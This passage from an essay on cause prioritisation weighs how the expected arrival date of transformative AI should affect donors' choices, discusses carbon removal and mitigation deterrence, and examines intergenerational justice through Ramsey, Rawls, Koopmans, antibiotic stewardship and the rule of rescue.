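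These numbers are very rough. Forethought calls many of them guesses and says a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked 2027 first. Regardless of the numbers, a donor who compares only how much risk they can remove leaves out half of the calculation.

In the two-date example, each side's argument can change the answer.

| Assumption | Value of the quick project | Value of the slow project |
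|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Avoiding catastrophe is worth 40% more if AI arrives late | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| The quick project also cuts the late risk by 0.5 points | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Both | 1.09 | 0.98 |

The dispute therefore depends partly on how well work done quickly stays useful, which is easier to check than how good the world will be after 2035. Donors could look at how much of the safety work from five years ago researchers still use.

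The best timing also depends on who is deciding. Ord thinks governments and universities do too little to prepare for an early arrival, but that people who already work on AI safety may do too little to prepare for a late one. Forethought advises experienced researchers who can start immediately to concentrate on early arrival, because there would be a shortage of people on that timescale. It advises funders to plan for arrival around 2035, because it would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. For work on improving the future once people have avoided a takeover, it tentatively suggests planning for dates as late as 2045.

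This advice is compatible with Coefficient's rush to spend, because money meant to be useful in 2035 can still do the most good if an organisation gets it now and has nine years to grow. Coefficient also plans for a range of arrival dates, with one team preparing for arrival within a few years and its other AI teams spreading their work across early and late dates.

Diminishing returns are a good reason to spread money this way. Suppose the donor in the example splits a budget between the two projects, and the returns to each diminish as steeply as Cook and Corlouer assumed for research. In the basic case, the best split gives the quick project about 45% of the budget. If avoiding catastrophe is worth 40% more when AI arrives late, the quick project should still get a third.

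If the chance of early arrival then rises from 30% to 40% in the basic case, the best share for the quick project goes up from 45% to 60%. But a donor who stayed at 45% would lose only about 1% of the benefit, while one who had put everything into the slow project would lose nearly half.

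## Do projects that pay off after the arrival lose their point?

Donors who want to make AI safer have to act before very capable AI arrives. In most other causes, much of the good that donations do comes years or decades later. A school raises its pupils' earnings for forty years, and a campaign for farm animals may need ten years to change a law. If very capable AI arrives in the meantime, those benefits may never come, or may come even without the donors' help.

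Some people who fund or work for charities have concluded that they should drop projects that would pay off only after transformative AI arrives. They argue that good AI will solve the problems these projects address, that bad AI will make those problems irrelevant, or that the upheaval will make present plans obsolete.

### If AI solves the problem

If AI far more capable than any person arrives and does what people want, it might wipe out malaria, end factory farming and teach every child, which would leave today's charities with little to do. But those charities would still have helped people until then. If malaria ends in five years, bed nets will have saved lives throughout those five years.

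An invention also has to reach the people who need it. Effective HIV drugs have existed since the 1990s, yet people still die of AIDS where nobody pays for the drugs or runs the clinics. AI may be much better at finding a drug than at persuading a parliament to fund it. AI is less likely to solve a problem by itself if the solution also needs money, new laws and a change in what people want.

Both sides of a dispute can use AI. No industry will use it to oppose malaria control, but meat companies will use it to make factory farming cheaper. AI might invent a cheap way to grow meat from animal cells, though companies would still have to build the factories, and many shoppers have been reluctant to eat such meat. Optimists reply that investors could build many factories at once and finish in a couple of years, but nobody knows how long it would take. AI that does what most people want may also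 do nothing to end factory farming, since most people buy factory-farmed products.

The argument also applies to AI safety. If future AI will do everything better than people can, it will do safety research better too. But few people who make the argument want to stop funding that research now.

### If AI ends in disaster

A new school would be pointless if humans went extinct, but a 10% chance of extinction reduces the expected value of its later benefits by only 10%. People who worry about nuclear war still build schools, even though a war could destroy them. Some disasters would instead leave people living under a permanent dictatorship, or animals living in far more factory farms. Work that makes those outcomes less likely becomes more important if AI is coming.

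A better reason to switch to AI safety is that it might do more good. A donor can believe that a school will keep its full value and still think the same money would achieve ten times as much by reducing the risk from AI. To settle that, the donor has to compare the two causes directly. Showing that AI makes the school less valuable isn't enough, because AI might also make today's safety work obsolete.

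### If present plans become obsolete

AI may change laws, prices and politics so much that nobody can tell which projects will still make sense. On this view, charities should save their money and make new plans once things settle down.

However, planners nearly always know more later, so they need a further reason to think a particular wait is worthwhile. A charity that stops work for ten years loses its staff and what they know. Some knowledge will also stay useful after AI arrives. Research into what makes chickens suffer will probably still be correct, even if the poultry industry looks completely different. And if donors have no idea whether AI will help or hinder a project, the present plan may be their best guess.

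People have also overestimated how completely a new technology would change the world. In 1951 Bertrand Russell predicted that, unless something quite unforeseeable happened, the century would end with human extinction, a collapse into barbarism or a single world government. None of the three happened, and ordinary diplomacy and conventional weapons remained important. AI may have larger effects than nuclear weapons did, but those effects could still take decades to reach everyone.

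### Splitting the benefits at the arrival date

A donor can put all three arguments into one calculation:

value = benefits before arrival + q × benefits after arrival.

Here q is the chance that the later benefits still count. The donor estimates q by subtracting from 100% the chances that AI solves the problem, that AI leads to disaster, and that the project becomes obsolete for some other reason.

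The numbers below are only illustrative. Each project would produce 100 units of benefit if AI never came, and later benefits are not discounted.

- A malaria net protects a family for three years.
- A school raises its pupils' earnings from year 10 to year 50. There is a 50% chance that AI makes their schooling irrelevant to what they earn, a 10% chance of disaster and a 20% chance that the school becomes obsolete in some other way, so q is 20%.
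- A dam takes five years to build and supplies water and power for the next fifty. People will probably still need both, so q is 60%.

| Project | Arrival in 3 years | Arrival in 15 years | Arrival in 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria net | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| School | 20 | 30 | 100 |
| Dam | 60 | 68 | 100 |

If AI arrives in 15 years, for example, the dam will have worked for ten of its fifty years. Its total is 20 units for those years plus 60% of the other 80, or 68 units.

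An early arrival favours projects with quick benefits, but it doesn't always change which project is best. Suppose that, without AI, a pound spent on the dam would do 1.5 times as much good as a pound spent on nets. The dam is still slightly better if AI arrives in 15 years (102 to 100) and slightly worse if it arrives in three (90 to 100). If AI arrives in three years, the school matches the nets only if it would have done five times as much good per pound without AI.

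Uncertainty about when AI will arrive makes little difference here. If AI has the same chance of arriving each year until it does, and the average wait is 15 years, the dam's value stays at 68 and the school's rises to 34. The net's value falls to 91 at worst, because AI might arrive while the family is still using it.

If AI designs a perfect malaria vaccine in three years but it takes another twelve to reach the family's village, the donor should use the 15-year column.

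For some projects, q should be a multiplier greater than 1, because their later benefits would be larger with AI than without it. If AI makes it easy to learn how to build a biological weapon, for example, controls on the ingredients become more valuable.

Existing AI can also change which project is best. Rising Academies, a network of schools, tested an AI maths tutor on WhatsApp with 637 pupils in Ghana. After eight months, the pupils who used it had gained 5.13 points on a 35-question test, compared with 2.12 for the others, though a quarter of the pupils had dropped out. A donor who expects AI to transform work soon may still prefer nets to any kind of schooling, but one who wants to fund education could choose something that helps pupils this year instead of a new building.

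### Preventing a death now

The table counts the whole benefit of saving a life at the moment the net prevents the death. This timing may seem wrong, because if AI arrives in three years, nearly all of a saved child's life will come afterwards.

Suppose the child would live another 60 years, 3 before the arrival and 57 after it. If there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone, the child can expect 3 + 0.9 × 57 = 54.3 years, a loss of less than a tenth. If a good arrival lengthened the child's life by seven years, that would more than make up for the loss, and surviving until the arrival could be worth far more.

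The value of preventing a death falls a lot only if disaster is likely. With a 50% chance that AI kills everyone, the child can expect 31.5 years of life, but that risk would also halve the later benefits of the school and the dam.

A very early arrival can reduce the number of deaths a net prevents. If a cure reaches the village after one year, the net's last two years of protection may be worth nothing. But a child who would have died of malaria this month still gains as much from the net as before.

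### Carbon removal and present emission cuts

Climate policy provides some evidence of what happens when people plan around a future technology. Most plans for limiting global warming assume that people will later remove large amounts of carbon dioxide from the air. They could plant forests, burn crops for energy and store the carbon underground, or filter the air with machines. *Fair carbon removal obligations under climate response uncertainty* reports that researchers first saw carbon removal as a potential "game changer" and now consider it "unavoidable" because countries kept failing to cut emissions.

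Expecting carbon removal may weaken emissions cuts, an effect researchers call mitigation deterrence. If governments allow more emissions now because they expect to remove the carbon later, and removal then fails, they can't go back and make the cuts they skipped. Several polluters may also count on the same removal capacity. An airline, a steelmaker and a farmers' association might each assume that future machines will remove its emissions, when there will be enough machines for only one of them.

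Politicians often reply that the world needs to "do both", cutting emissions and removing carbon. Markusson argues in *Beyond 'doing both'* that this phrase does little to keep the prospect of removal from deterring emission cuts unless the speaker explains what it means in practice, including how small a part removal can play compared with those cuts.

*Confronting mitigation deterrence in low-carbon scenarios* (Grant, Hawkes and colleagues, 2021) works out how much the possibility of failure should matter. It uses a model of the world's energy system to find the cheapest way to keep warming to about 1.75 °C.

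| What planners believe about removal after 2030 | Best level of CO₂ emissions in 2030 (billion tonnes a year) |
|---|---|
| It will certainly work | 28.6 |
| It has a 20% chance of failing | about 12 |
| It will certainly fail | 12.1 |

With a 20% chance that carbon removal fails, planners should cut emissions about as much as if they knew it would fail. The model requires them to meet the temperature limit in every case, and it has no path that stays within 1.75 °C if the world cuts slowly in the 2020s and removal then fails. Even a small chance of failure therefore requires nearly the full cut. Real governments can miss a target slightly, so the model probably exaggerates how much they should respond to a small risk. The extra cut is smaller with a 2 °C limit, which is easier to meet. Across the two limits, a 20% chance of failure leads to extra cuts of 3 to 17 billion tonnes in 2030.

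Grant and colleagues also modelled a world in which carbon removal is always ten years away. Every decade, planners cut emissions less because they expect removal in the next one, but it never arrives. Warming ends up 0.2–0.3 °C above the target. In the opposite case, countries cut emissions as if removal would never work, then use it as an extra when it does. Under the 1.75 °C plan, warming at the end of the century is then only about 1.2 °C. The total cost is 20% higher than meeting the target without any removal.

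### Does the prospect of removal weaken support for cuts?

These model runs assume that planners cut less when they expect removal. Boldrini, Bosetti and Nunnari (2024), in *Negative Emission Technologies and Climate Cooperation*, tested whether people behave that way in a game with 600 participants. Groups of five shared a stock of 100 units. The stock grew back if they took no more than 50 in a round. Otherwise, it ran out and the game ended. Some groups could pay to restore a stock they had used up. The price was either 25 or 75 units, and the option was available either for certain or with a 50% chance.

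Participants relied heavily on restoration, instead of limiting what they took, only when it was both cheap and certain. This was also the only version in which that choice made sense for the group, because taking all 100 units and paying 25 for restoration leaves 75, compared with 50 for taking the safe amount. But the option to restore did not help groups earn more or keep the stock for longer, and it made earnings within groups more unequal. The players knew the exact price and odds, whereas governments may wrongly believe that carbon removal will be cheap and certain.

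Studies of public opinion have had mixed results. EPIC, an energy policy institute at the University of Chicago, describes a survey of nearly 1,000 American adults. Reading about removal technologies made climate change seem less threatening, which in turn reduced support for policies to cut emissions. Reading about planting forests did not have this effect. In 2022, a study by the same researchers seemed to point the other way, as the title of Ford School's *U-M study finds discussing carbon dioxide removal does not limit climate policy* (2022) indicates. Sloot and Bostrom (2024), in *The role of framing in public support for direct air capture*, also conclude that earlier studies have not consistently found deterrence. (This is Ann Bostrom, not the philosopher Nick Bostrom.)

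The largest test, Merk and Wagner's *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, used Facebook advertisements seen by about 340,000 people to compare messages about cutting emissions with messages about removing carbon or reflecting sunlight away from the Earth. Most comparisons showed little difference, except in sign-ups to an environmental group's newsletter. Among liberals, 2.06% signed up after a message about cutting emissions, compared with 1.2–1.3% after a message about removing carbon. Sign-ups also fell by about half among moderates, while the change among conservatives was not statistically significant.

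Sign-ups fell even when the message told readers not to let removal distract them from cutting emissions. This fits Markusson's doubts about simple reassurances, but sign-ups may have fallen just because removal is a less appealing subject for an ad. Clicking on an ad is also a weak measure of support for climate policy.

None of these studies tests how governments and companies behave, which is the main worry. Merk and Wagner suggest that the effect may depend more on vested interests and on what politicians think the public wants than on public opinion itself. The evidence that carbon removal makes voters less willing to cut emissions is weak, but we can infer little from it about whether a government would use removal as an excuse.

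### When some delay is justified

Relying on future carbon removal instead of some present emissions cuts can be sensible. In Grant and colleagues' model, meeting the 1.75 °C target costs about 1% of GDP over the century if removal works and about 3% if it is unavailable. Without removal, costs peak at 5–6% of GDP in the mid-2030s, and the sudden change could be especially hard on poorer households.

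But the savings from a general delay may be small. *Economics of limiting cumulative CO2 emissions* (2017) compares early cuts with a slower start under the same limit on total emissions. Starting slowly saves at most 0.1% of world output at present, but people have to cut emissions much faster later, when each further cut costs much more.

Whether to delay a cut therefore depends on how much it costs. Suppose removing a tonne of carbon dioxide in 25 years will cost $200. At a discount rate of 3%, that is equivalent to $96 today. If removal were certain to work, it would make sense to make every cut that costs less than $96 a tonne now and rely on later removal in place of the more expensive cuts.

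Now suppose there is a 20% chance that removal fails, and that a tonne left in the air does $300 of harm in today's money. The expected cost of waiting is 0.8 × $96 + 0.2 × $300, or about $136. Any cut that costs less than that should go ahead now. The true threshold is higher, because the carbon also warms the planet during the 25 years before removal.

A higher discount rate makes waiting look cheaper. At 5%, the threshold falls from $136 to $107. Grant and colleagues find the same effect when removal is certain to work, with the best level of emissions in 2030 rising from 20.1 billion tonnes at a discount rate of 1% to 28.6 billion at 5%.

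*Optimal Climate Strategy with Mitigation, Carbon Removal, and Solar Geoengineering* (2019) assumes that emissions cuts and carbon removal will both get cheaper over time. Even so, most of the reduction should come from ordinary cuts while they cost less per tonne than removal. With the numbers above, an airline could reasonably put off a change that costs $400 a tonne, but a power company that can replace a coal plant for $30 a tonne should do it now.

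## Is it fair to withhold goods from people now for the sake of later benefits?

Some policies burden later people, as when an airline puts off an expensive emissions cut and leaves them to remove its carbon. Other policies burden people now, so that some go without a medicine or some income and others have more later. Adding up the total gains and losses doesn't show who gains and who loses. That matters only if the people who go without are not the ones who gain.

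### The same people or different people

Patients with hepatitis C who turned down interferon gave up a treatment in the hope of getting a better one themselves. Some of them may have chosen badly, but they did nobody an injustice. If a clinic refuses a patient interferon to pay for someone else's treatment five years later, the patient can ask why they should bear the cost. Only this second case raises a question of justice between persons. (A clinic that makes patients wait for their own good may wrong them too, but by taking away their choice.)

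It can make sense for one person to accept a bad week for the sake of a good month, because they live through both. If someone else gets the good month, the person who had the bad week isn't compensated. The American philosopher John Rawls thought that utilitarians, who aim for the greatest total well-being, overlook this difference.

Frank Ramsey's theory of saving, the source of the Ramsey rule, does not distinguish between giving up goods for one's own later benefit and giving them up for someone else's. Partha Dasgupta explains in *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2019) that the model in effect has one person alive at each date, so it treats a person's own old age and somebody else's youth the same way. Dasgupta doubts that a single formula suits both cases but thinks it does little harm as an approximation.

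Ramsey may have distinguished between a personal discount rate and a rate for society. His 1928 paper condemned giving less weight to later well-being, yet in an earlier after-dinner talk he had sounded much less concerned about the distant future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) offer an explanation from the economist Ken-Ichi Akao, who thinks the talk expressed the personal rate and the paper the social one. The distinction matters because a government that neglects later people harms others, whereas people who neglect their own old age mostly harm themselves.

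Whether withholding goods is fair depends partly on the length of the wait, because that affects how many of the people who go without will later benefit. Suppose a town cuts its clinic's budget to build a better hospital. If the hospital opens in a year, nearly everyone who went without care can use it. If it opens in 20 years, many of them will have died or moved away, and if it opens in 100 years, all of them will have. Even a one-year wait can be unjust to someone who dies during it for lack of treatment, because that person loses care and never benefits from the hospital.

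### The case for sacrifice

The English philosopher Henry Sidgwick expressed the principle of time neutrality when he wrote that "the time at which a man exists cannot affect the value of his happiness". A headache next century hurts as much as one today, and the person who has it is just as real. Ramsey called discounting later well-being "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to a weak imagination.

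Time neutrality rules out only pure time preference (δ). A time-neutral planner can still give less weight to a later pound because it will go to someone richer, and less weight to a later benefit because it may never happen. Sidgwick made an exception for uncertainty in the same passage.

Over long periods, even a small δ matters. If δ is 3% a year, saving a life in 100 years counts 5% as much as saving one today. At the British Treasury's 0.5%, it counts 61% as much.

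The case for withholding goods now grows stronger with the number of people who will benefit later. Suppose a policy takes a year of healthy life from each of 1,000 people and gives one extra healthy day to each of ten million later people. The loss is 1,000 years and the gain is about 27,000, so someone who counts only the total should adopt the policy. By that standard, almost any present sacrifice can be justified if enough people benefit for long enough.

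How much would a time-neutral society save? Suppose all income comes from capital, including skills and natural resources, and capital earns a return r forever. If people save a share s of their income, their capital and spending grow by s × r a year. The Ramsey rule says that spending should grow by (r − δ)/η a year, where η measures how fast the value of an extra pound falls as people get richer. Setting the two growth rates equal gives

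s = (r − δ)/(ηr).

Dasgupta applies this formula with a return of 5% and the values that the economists William Cline, William Nordhaus and Nicholas Stern used in their work on climate change.

| Economist | δ | η | Best share of income to save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | 3% | 1 | 40% |
| Cline | 0 | 1.5 | 67% |
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 98% |

Dasgupta calls the 98% saving rate outlandish, especially since the formula gives the same rate however poor people are at the start, even if they are starving. The model also contains no new inventions. If a coming technology will make later people rich whether or not anyone saves for them, the case for saving is weaker.

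These figures don't refute time neutrality, though, because a planner can reject extreme sacrifices by giving more weight to the poor, without discounting people who live later. With δ at zero, the formula becomes s = 1/η, so a society with an η of 4 should save only 25%.

### Will later people need it less?

On the priority view, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. If the economy grows by 10% a year for 20 years after a technological boom, people will be 6.7 times as rich as they are now. Taking money from people now to benefit those richer people would then be like taxing the poor to help the rich.

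This argument is good for money but weaker for medicine, because living in a rich society doesn't help someone who dies at 30 of an infection that no drug can treat. That person is about as badly off as someone who dies at 30 today, so on the priority view we should care about them as much. Priority depends on how well off each person would be without the benefit, and the growth of average income is only a rough guide to that.

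The priority view can also demand more sacrifice than it prevents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* warns that it may require large losses now for tiny improvements in the lives of very many later people, unless those people will be better off than nearly everyone alive today. So it protects present people only if the future goes well. In the case of the ten million extra days, the priority view would make no difference if the later people were as badly off as the present ones.

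Investment makes resources grow, so saving tends to leave later people richer than those who saved. This is a reason to favour the present. But some resources run out. Dasgupta and Heal showed in 1974 that if production depends on one of these, a society that discounts later well-being may eventually consume almost nothing. Robert Solow found in the same year that, without discounting, consumption could keep rising in such an economy. So whether discounting protects or harms poorer generations depends on what the economy can produce.

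### How much must each generation save?

Rawls agreed with Sidgwick and Ramsey that living later does not weaken a person's claim, but he rejected the aim of maximizing total well-being. He instead proposed a "just savings" principle, based on a thought experiment in which people choose a rule for saving without knowing which generation they belong to. They should choose the rule they would want all earlier generations to have followed.

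Rawls thought that people who didn't know which generation they belonged to would agree on a two-stage rule for saving. While a society is too poor to support just institutions, such as fair courts and basic liberties, each generation must save to help build them. Once those institutions are secure, justice no longer requires anyone to make later people richer. Each generation must still maintain them and, Rawls added, leave its successors at least the equivalent of what it received.

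According to a chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of Intergenerational Ethics* (2021), this principle differs from the utilitarian theory in the aim it sets for saving and in requiring generations to fairly share the burden of reaching that aim. A rich country could use it to justify asking patients to help maintain hospitals or a stable climate, but not to justify making them go without so that people in the next century live to 150.

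Under Rawls's just savings principle, the first generation saves for later ones but inherits nothing, so it has no obvious reason to agree. Rawls at first assumed that people care about their descendants. He later dropped this assumption and relied on the requirement that people choose a rule they would want earlier generations to have followed, whether or not those generations actually did.

Rawls's principle is also imprecise. He gave no savings rate, and it is unclear which medical advances a just society needs. Most fall somewhere between a cure for a plague that threatens to bring down the government, which would count, and a cure for baldness, which would not. The principle is also little help in deciding whether a hospital may refuse a particular patient a particular drug.

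### Working for people who live later

Alexander Herzen, a nineteenth-century Russian writer, complained that human progress is a kind of "chronological unfairness", because later people profit from the work of earlier ones without making the same sacrifices. Immanuel Kant had earlier found it disconcerting that many generations should work on a building that only the last would live in.

Rawls quoted both and thought their reaction natural but misplaced. He argued that our inability to do anything for people who are already dead is a fact about the world, neither just nor unjust. Justice concerns how people respond to that fact, for instance by limiting how much each generation has to give up.

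Most people have also inherited a great deal. A diabetic today depends on insulin, which doctors first tested on patients a century ago, so it seems fair to ask that diabetic to contribute to research for later patients. This is a good reply to people who object to paying tax for research, but a poor one to somebody who would die without a drug that the government wants to keep for later. Herzen's complaint is strongest in that case, because what people have inherited is of little use to them if they are about to die.

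But the living also have all the power. They can use up or ruin a resource, and people who will be born in 2100 can't vote, sue or protest. Later people are therefore more likely to get too little consideration than too much, especially since the living have a stake in how much they decide they can fairly be asked to give up.

### Comparing people one at a time

Adding up benefits can lead to conclusions that many people find repellent. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines a worker at a television station who is trapped under equipment and receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing the worker would interrupt the broadcast of a football match that millions are watching. Scanlon thinks we should rescue the worker at once, however many viewers there are, because no single viewer would lose nearly as much as the worker suffers.

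On this view, we compare one person's claim with another's and never add claims together. Present patients shouldn't lose a year of healthy life so that ten million later people can each gain a day, because no later person has a complaint as serious as a present patient's. The same would be true if the ten million people were alive today.

In 1977 the philosopher John Taurek argued that if we can save either one stranger or five, all with equally strong claims, we should toss a coin to give everyone the same chance. Few people accept this. Scanlon answers that the one stranger's claim balances the claim of one of the five, and the other four then break the tie. On this view, numbers count when each person's life is at stake, but not when one person's life is weighed against many people's enjoyment of a football match.

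The method is harder to apply to later people than to contemporaries, because large policies affect who meets whom, and so who is born. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Erasmus, the European student exchange programme, which the European Commission thinks may have led to more than a million babies. If a drug policy has effects on that scale, the people who fall ill in 100 years will be different from those who would have lived under another policy, so none of them can say that they would have been better off if we had chosen differently.

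Some philosophers conclude that we can't wrong people who wouldn't have existed if we had chosen differently. Others commonly reply that we wrong anyone whom our choices leave below a minimum standard, such as enough food and health for a decent life, whoever they turn out to be. That seems right for serious illness. If a hospital buries a drum of toxic waste that poisons children a century later, it would be strange to defend the hospital by saying that other children would have been born if it had buried the drum elsewhere.

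### If waiting always makes things better

Someone who wants the greatest total benefit faces a problem even if nobody objects to the sacrifice. The philosopher John Pollock illustrated it in 1983 with a bottle of "EverBetter Wine", which improves forever. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes his question, "When should we drink it?" Whenever we drink it, the wine would have been better if we had waited longer.

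If a wine gets better every year, an immortal owner should not drink it today, because it will be better next year. The same reasoning applies every year after that, so there is no best date to drink it. But an owner who always waits never drinks the wine, which is worse than drinking it today.

*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) discusses several puzzles like this. In one, God offers a man in purgatory two days in heaven if he first spends a day in hell. The man accepts. Every evening after that, God offers the same deal again, to begin immediately, and the man accepts. He therefore spends eternity in hell, although each deal looked good.

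His mistake was to judge each offer without considering what he would do about the next. Suppose the wine passes down a family and each owner leaves it for the next to enjoy. An owner who can see that every later owner will do the same should open the bottle now.

A sensible owner's options depend on how the wine improves. If it halves its distance from perfection every ten years, it will be more than 99% of the way there after 70 years, and any late date is nearly as good as any other. If it improves without limit, Arntzenius and colleagues find no such guideline, and the owner can only say that year 200 is better than year 100. In either case the ability to commit to a date helps, because an owner who sticks to one will at least drink the wine.

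When Benjamin Franklin died in 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, with instructions to spend part of the money after 100 years and the rest after 200. Without those dates, the trustees could always have argued that another decade of growth would help more people.

Risk can also determine when the owner should drink the wine. If the wine gains one unit of quality each year and the bottle has a continuous 1% yearly risk of breaking, the owner should drink it after 100 years. But if its quality grows by 5% a year, the owner should still keep waiting, because a 1% risk is too small to offset that growth.

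### Koopmans and the postponed feast

The economist Tjalling Koopmans found the same problem in the theory of saving. In his 1965 model, the population grows forever at a steady rate and a planner gives every person equal weight. In *Population, Impartiality and Sustainability in the Neoclassical Growth Model*, Shiell (2005) explains why this planner has no best plan.

If people save a little more today, the economy has more capital, and everyone alive at some later date can use up the extra capital in a "splurge". A planner has to choose that date. If the population grows by 1% a year, twice as many people can enjoy the splurge in 70 years and four times as many in 140, provided that each generation invests enough to maintain the amount of capital per person. A later date is therefore always better, so nobody ever gets the splurge. Koopmans called this "the paradox of the indefinitely postponed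 splurge".

The planner can avoid this problem by giving equal weight to each generation's average well-being, but then a person in a large generation counts for less than a person in a small one. If the population grows 1% a year, somebody born 70 years from now counts for half as much as somebody born today, just as if the planner discounted people's well-being at 1% a year.

Koopmans concluded in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* that an endless future puts "mathematical limits on the autonomy of ethical thought". In the printed discussion of his paper, one participant objected that, by the same mathematics, zero is the only discount rate that works if the past is also endless and the economy stays the same size. The participant thought it a mistake to infer from either result what people are free to value.

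Real populations can't grow forever, so Koopmans's exact problem will never arise. A long but finite future still produces a milder version, in which most generations save and those near the end use up what is left. That may give the largest total, but it is the kind of unfairness between generations that Herzen complained about.

Shiell's solution is a contract between generations. Early generations give up some consumption to build the economy, and later ones agree to consume no more than the highest level that every generation after them can also have. Since consumption may never fall, no generation can plan a splurge, so none has a reason to save for one. Many economists will find the contract hard to accept because it forbids some plans that would make one generation better off and no other worse off.

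A related problem arises with a stock that can't be replenished. Suppose a country has a fixed amount of a drug that never spoils, and wants to treat all its future patients alike. If there will be infinitely many of them, each patient's equal share is zero. The formula for using up a limited stock gives the same result. With no substitute coming, the starting rate of use is r × S, where S is the stock and r is the rate at which later patients' benefits are discounted. If later patients count fully, r is zero, and so is the starting rate of use.

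If a free substitute is expected, even a planner who gives future benefits the same weight as present ones should use some of the stock now. The starting rate is (r + λ) × S a year, where r is the discount rate, λ is the substitute's annual arrival rate and S is the stock. This planner's r is zero, so the starting rate is 10% of the stock a year if λ is 0.1, and zero if no substitute is expected. People who expect a replacement know roughly how many patients have to share the old drug, because nobody will need it once the replacement arrives. A technology that keeps improving has the opposite effect, because people always have a reason to keep waiting.

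### Antibiotics

Doctors already withhold some antibiotics for the sake of later patients. Each time someone takes an antibiotic, bacteria that can survive it have a chance to multiply and spread. The World Health Organization therefore designates some antibiotics as a "reserve" for infections that resist other drugs. Many hospitals require doctors to get a specialist's permission before prescribing them.

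Much of the rationing of antibiotics does patients no harm, because the drugs don't work on colds. In other cases, patients give up a benefit. A child with an ear infection will usually recover within a few days without antibiotics, but the drugs might spare some children a day of pain.

Suppose that treating 1,000 such children spares each of them one day of pain, but the resistance it causes kills one later patient who would have lived another 40 years. The children gain 1,000 days in total and the later patient loses 14,600, so withholding the drug gives the larger total benefit. Comparing people one at a time also favors withholding it, because each child loses far less than the patient who would die. Rawls's principle supports withholding it too, since a generation that inherited working antibiotics should pass on something equivalent.

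A planner who counts lives and a doctor who considers only the current patient no longer agree when that patient is seriously ill. Suppose 100 patients have a dangerous infection. The standard drug would save 90 of them and the reserve drug 91, but using the reserve drug would lead to two later deaths from resistant bacteria. The planner will withhold the reserve drug, but the doctor will want to use it because it raises the patient's chance of survival by one percentage point.

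Doctors rarely risk a patient's life for the sake of later patients. They give strong antibiotics immediately to people with suspected sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and work out afterwards which drug was needed. Antibiotic policy is therefore good evidence that people accept small sacrifices for later patients, but only weak evidence that they would accept large ones.

Restricting antibiotics is unusually easy to justify to the people who go without them. A child who is refused antibiotics for an earache today may need one that still works at 40, so the people who lose and the people who gain are partly the same. The restriction is also in nearly everyone's interest before anyone knows who will get which infection.

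A coming technology changes how strict the rule should be, and in this case the sooner it is due, the less fair it is to withhold the drug. If the later death would happen in ten years and a new kind of antibiotic will replace the old one in two, the old drug doesn't need to stay effective for that long. The children can have it, and no later patient has a complaint. If the new antibiotic is 20 years away, the old one has to last, and the case for restricting it remains.

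### A person in view

In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling observed that if a six-year-old girl needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will keep her alive until Christmas, many strangers will send small donations. If the same people hear that hospitals will get worse without a sales tax, and that a few more patients will die as a result, hardly anyone will give money. The girl is an identified life, while the patients are statistical lives, because we know that some people will die but not who.

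In 1986, the bioethicist Albert Jonsen coined the term "rule of rescue" for the pull people feel to help identifiable people in need. It works strongly against saving for the future, because we can't yet identify the people who will need help in 20 years.

Some health systems partly accept the rule of rescue. Australia's committee for subsidising medicines may take it into account for a few patients with a severe, fatal disease and no other treatment. In Britain, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service on what to pay for, decided in 2008 not to adopt a separate rule of rescue, reasoning that other people would then go without the care they need.

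Defenders of the rule point out that an identified patient may face almost certain death, while each person in a large population faces only a tiny risk. If we compare people one at a time, the patient's claim is far stronger. This is the best argument for the rule, but it depends on comparing people before we know who will die. If a million people each face a risk of one in 10,000, about 100 will die, and each will lose as much as the patient would have. Not yet knowing who they are seems a poor reason to save one person instead of 100.

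There is a stronger case for a doctor's loyalty, because people trust doctors partly for putting the patient in front of them first, and that trust is worth protecting. It doesn't follow that a health minister should do the same. If a committee sets the rules on reserve antibiotics for everyone's benefit, doctors can stay loyal to their patients within those rules.

### Ten doses

Suppose a hospital has ten doses of a drug. It can give them to ten patients who will otherwise die this month, or to a laboratory that will use them to develop a technology that saves 100 other people. Each person saved gains the same number of years of life. The example assumes that the laboratory is certain to succeed and that nobody else could do the work, so it doesn't address how certain a real forecast would have to be. In three versions of the case, the technology saves the 100 people in one year, 20 years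 or 100 years.

| Position | In 1 year | In 20 years | In 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every life equally | The 100 | The 100 | The 100 |
| Discount later lives by 3% a year | The 100 | The 100 | The ten |
| Count only people alive now | The 100 | Probably the 100 | The ten |
| Priority to the worse off | The 100 | Usually the 100 | Depends on how well off they are |
| Compare people one at a time, with numbers breaking ties | The 100 | The 100 | The 100 |
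| Give everyone an equal chance | Toss a coin | Toss a coin | Toss a coin |
| Rule of rescue | The ten | The ten | The ten |

Only pure time preference makes the technology's arrival date matter in itself. At a rate of 3% a year, the 100 lives count as 97 if the technology comes in one year, 55 if it comes in 20 and five if it comes in 100. After 78 years they count as fewer than 10, and using the resources now becomes the better choice. At the Treasury's rate of 0.5%, this would take more than 460 years. It is hard to see how the hospital could justify counting the 100 people for less only because they were born later.

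If only people already alive count, as in Bostrom's analysis of superintelligence, the date of the benefit matters because it determines how many of the 100 recipients count. With a delay of one year, nearly all of them are alive today. With a delay of 20 years, most are alive today if the disease kills adults, but none are if it kills infants. With a delay of 100 years, hardly any are alive today.

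On the priority view, the date matters only if later people have better lives even without the technology. Suppose the ten would die at 30 and the 100 at 90. To favour the ten, each of them must count more than ten times as much as each of the 100. Even if a person's weight fell with the square of the age at which they would die, the 100 would win narrowly, because each would count a ninth as much and together they would count as 11. (Whether the young should go before the old when both are alive now is a separate dispute.)

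Rawls's principle has no clear answer if the later benefits are one year away, because it covers relations between generations and the 110 people are contemporaries. If the benefits are 100 years away, it probably allows the hospital to treat the ten. A society with secure and just institutions has no duty to keep improving medicine by withholding treatment from them, unless the disease puts those institutions at risk.

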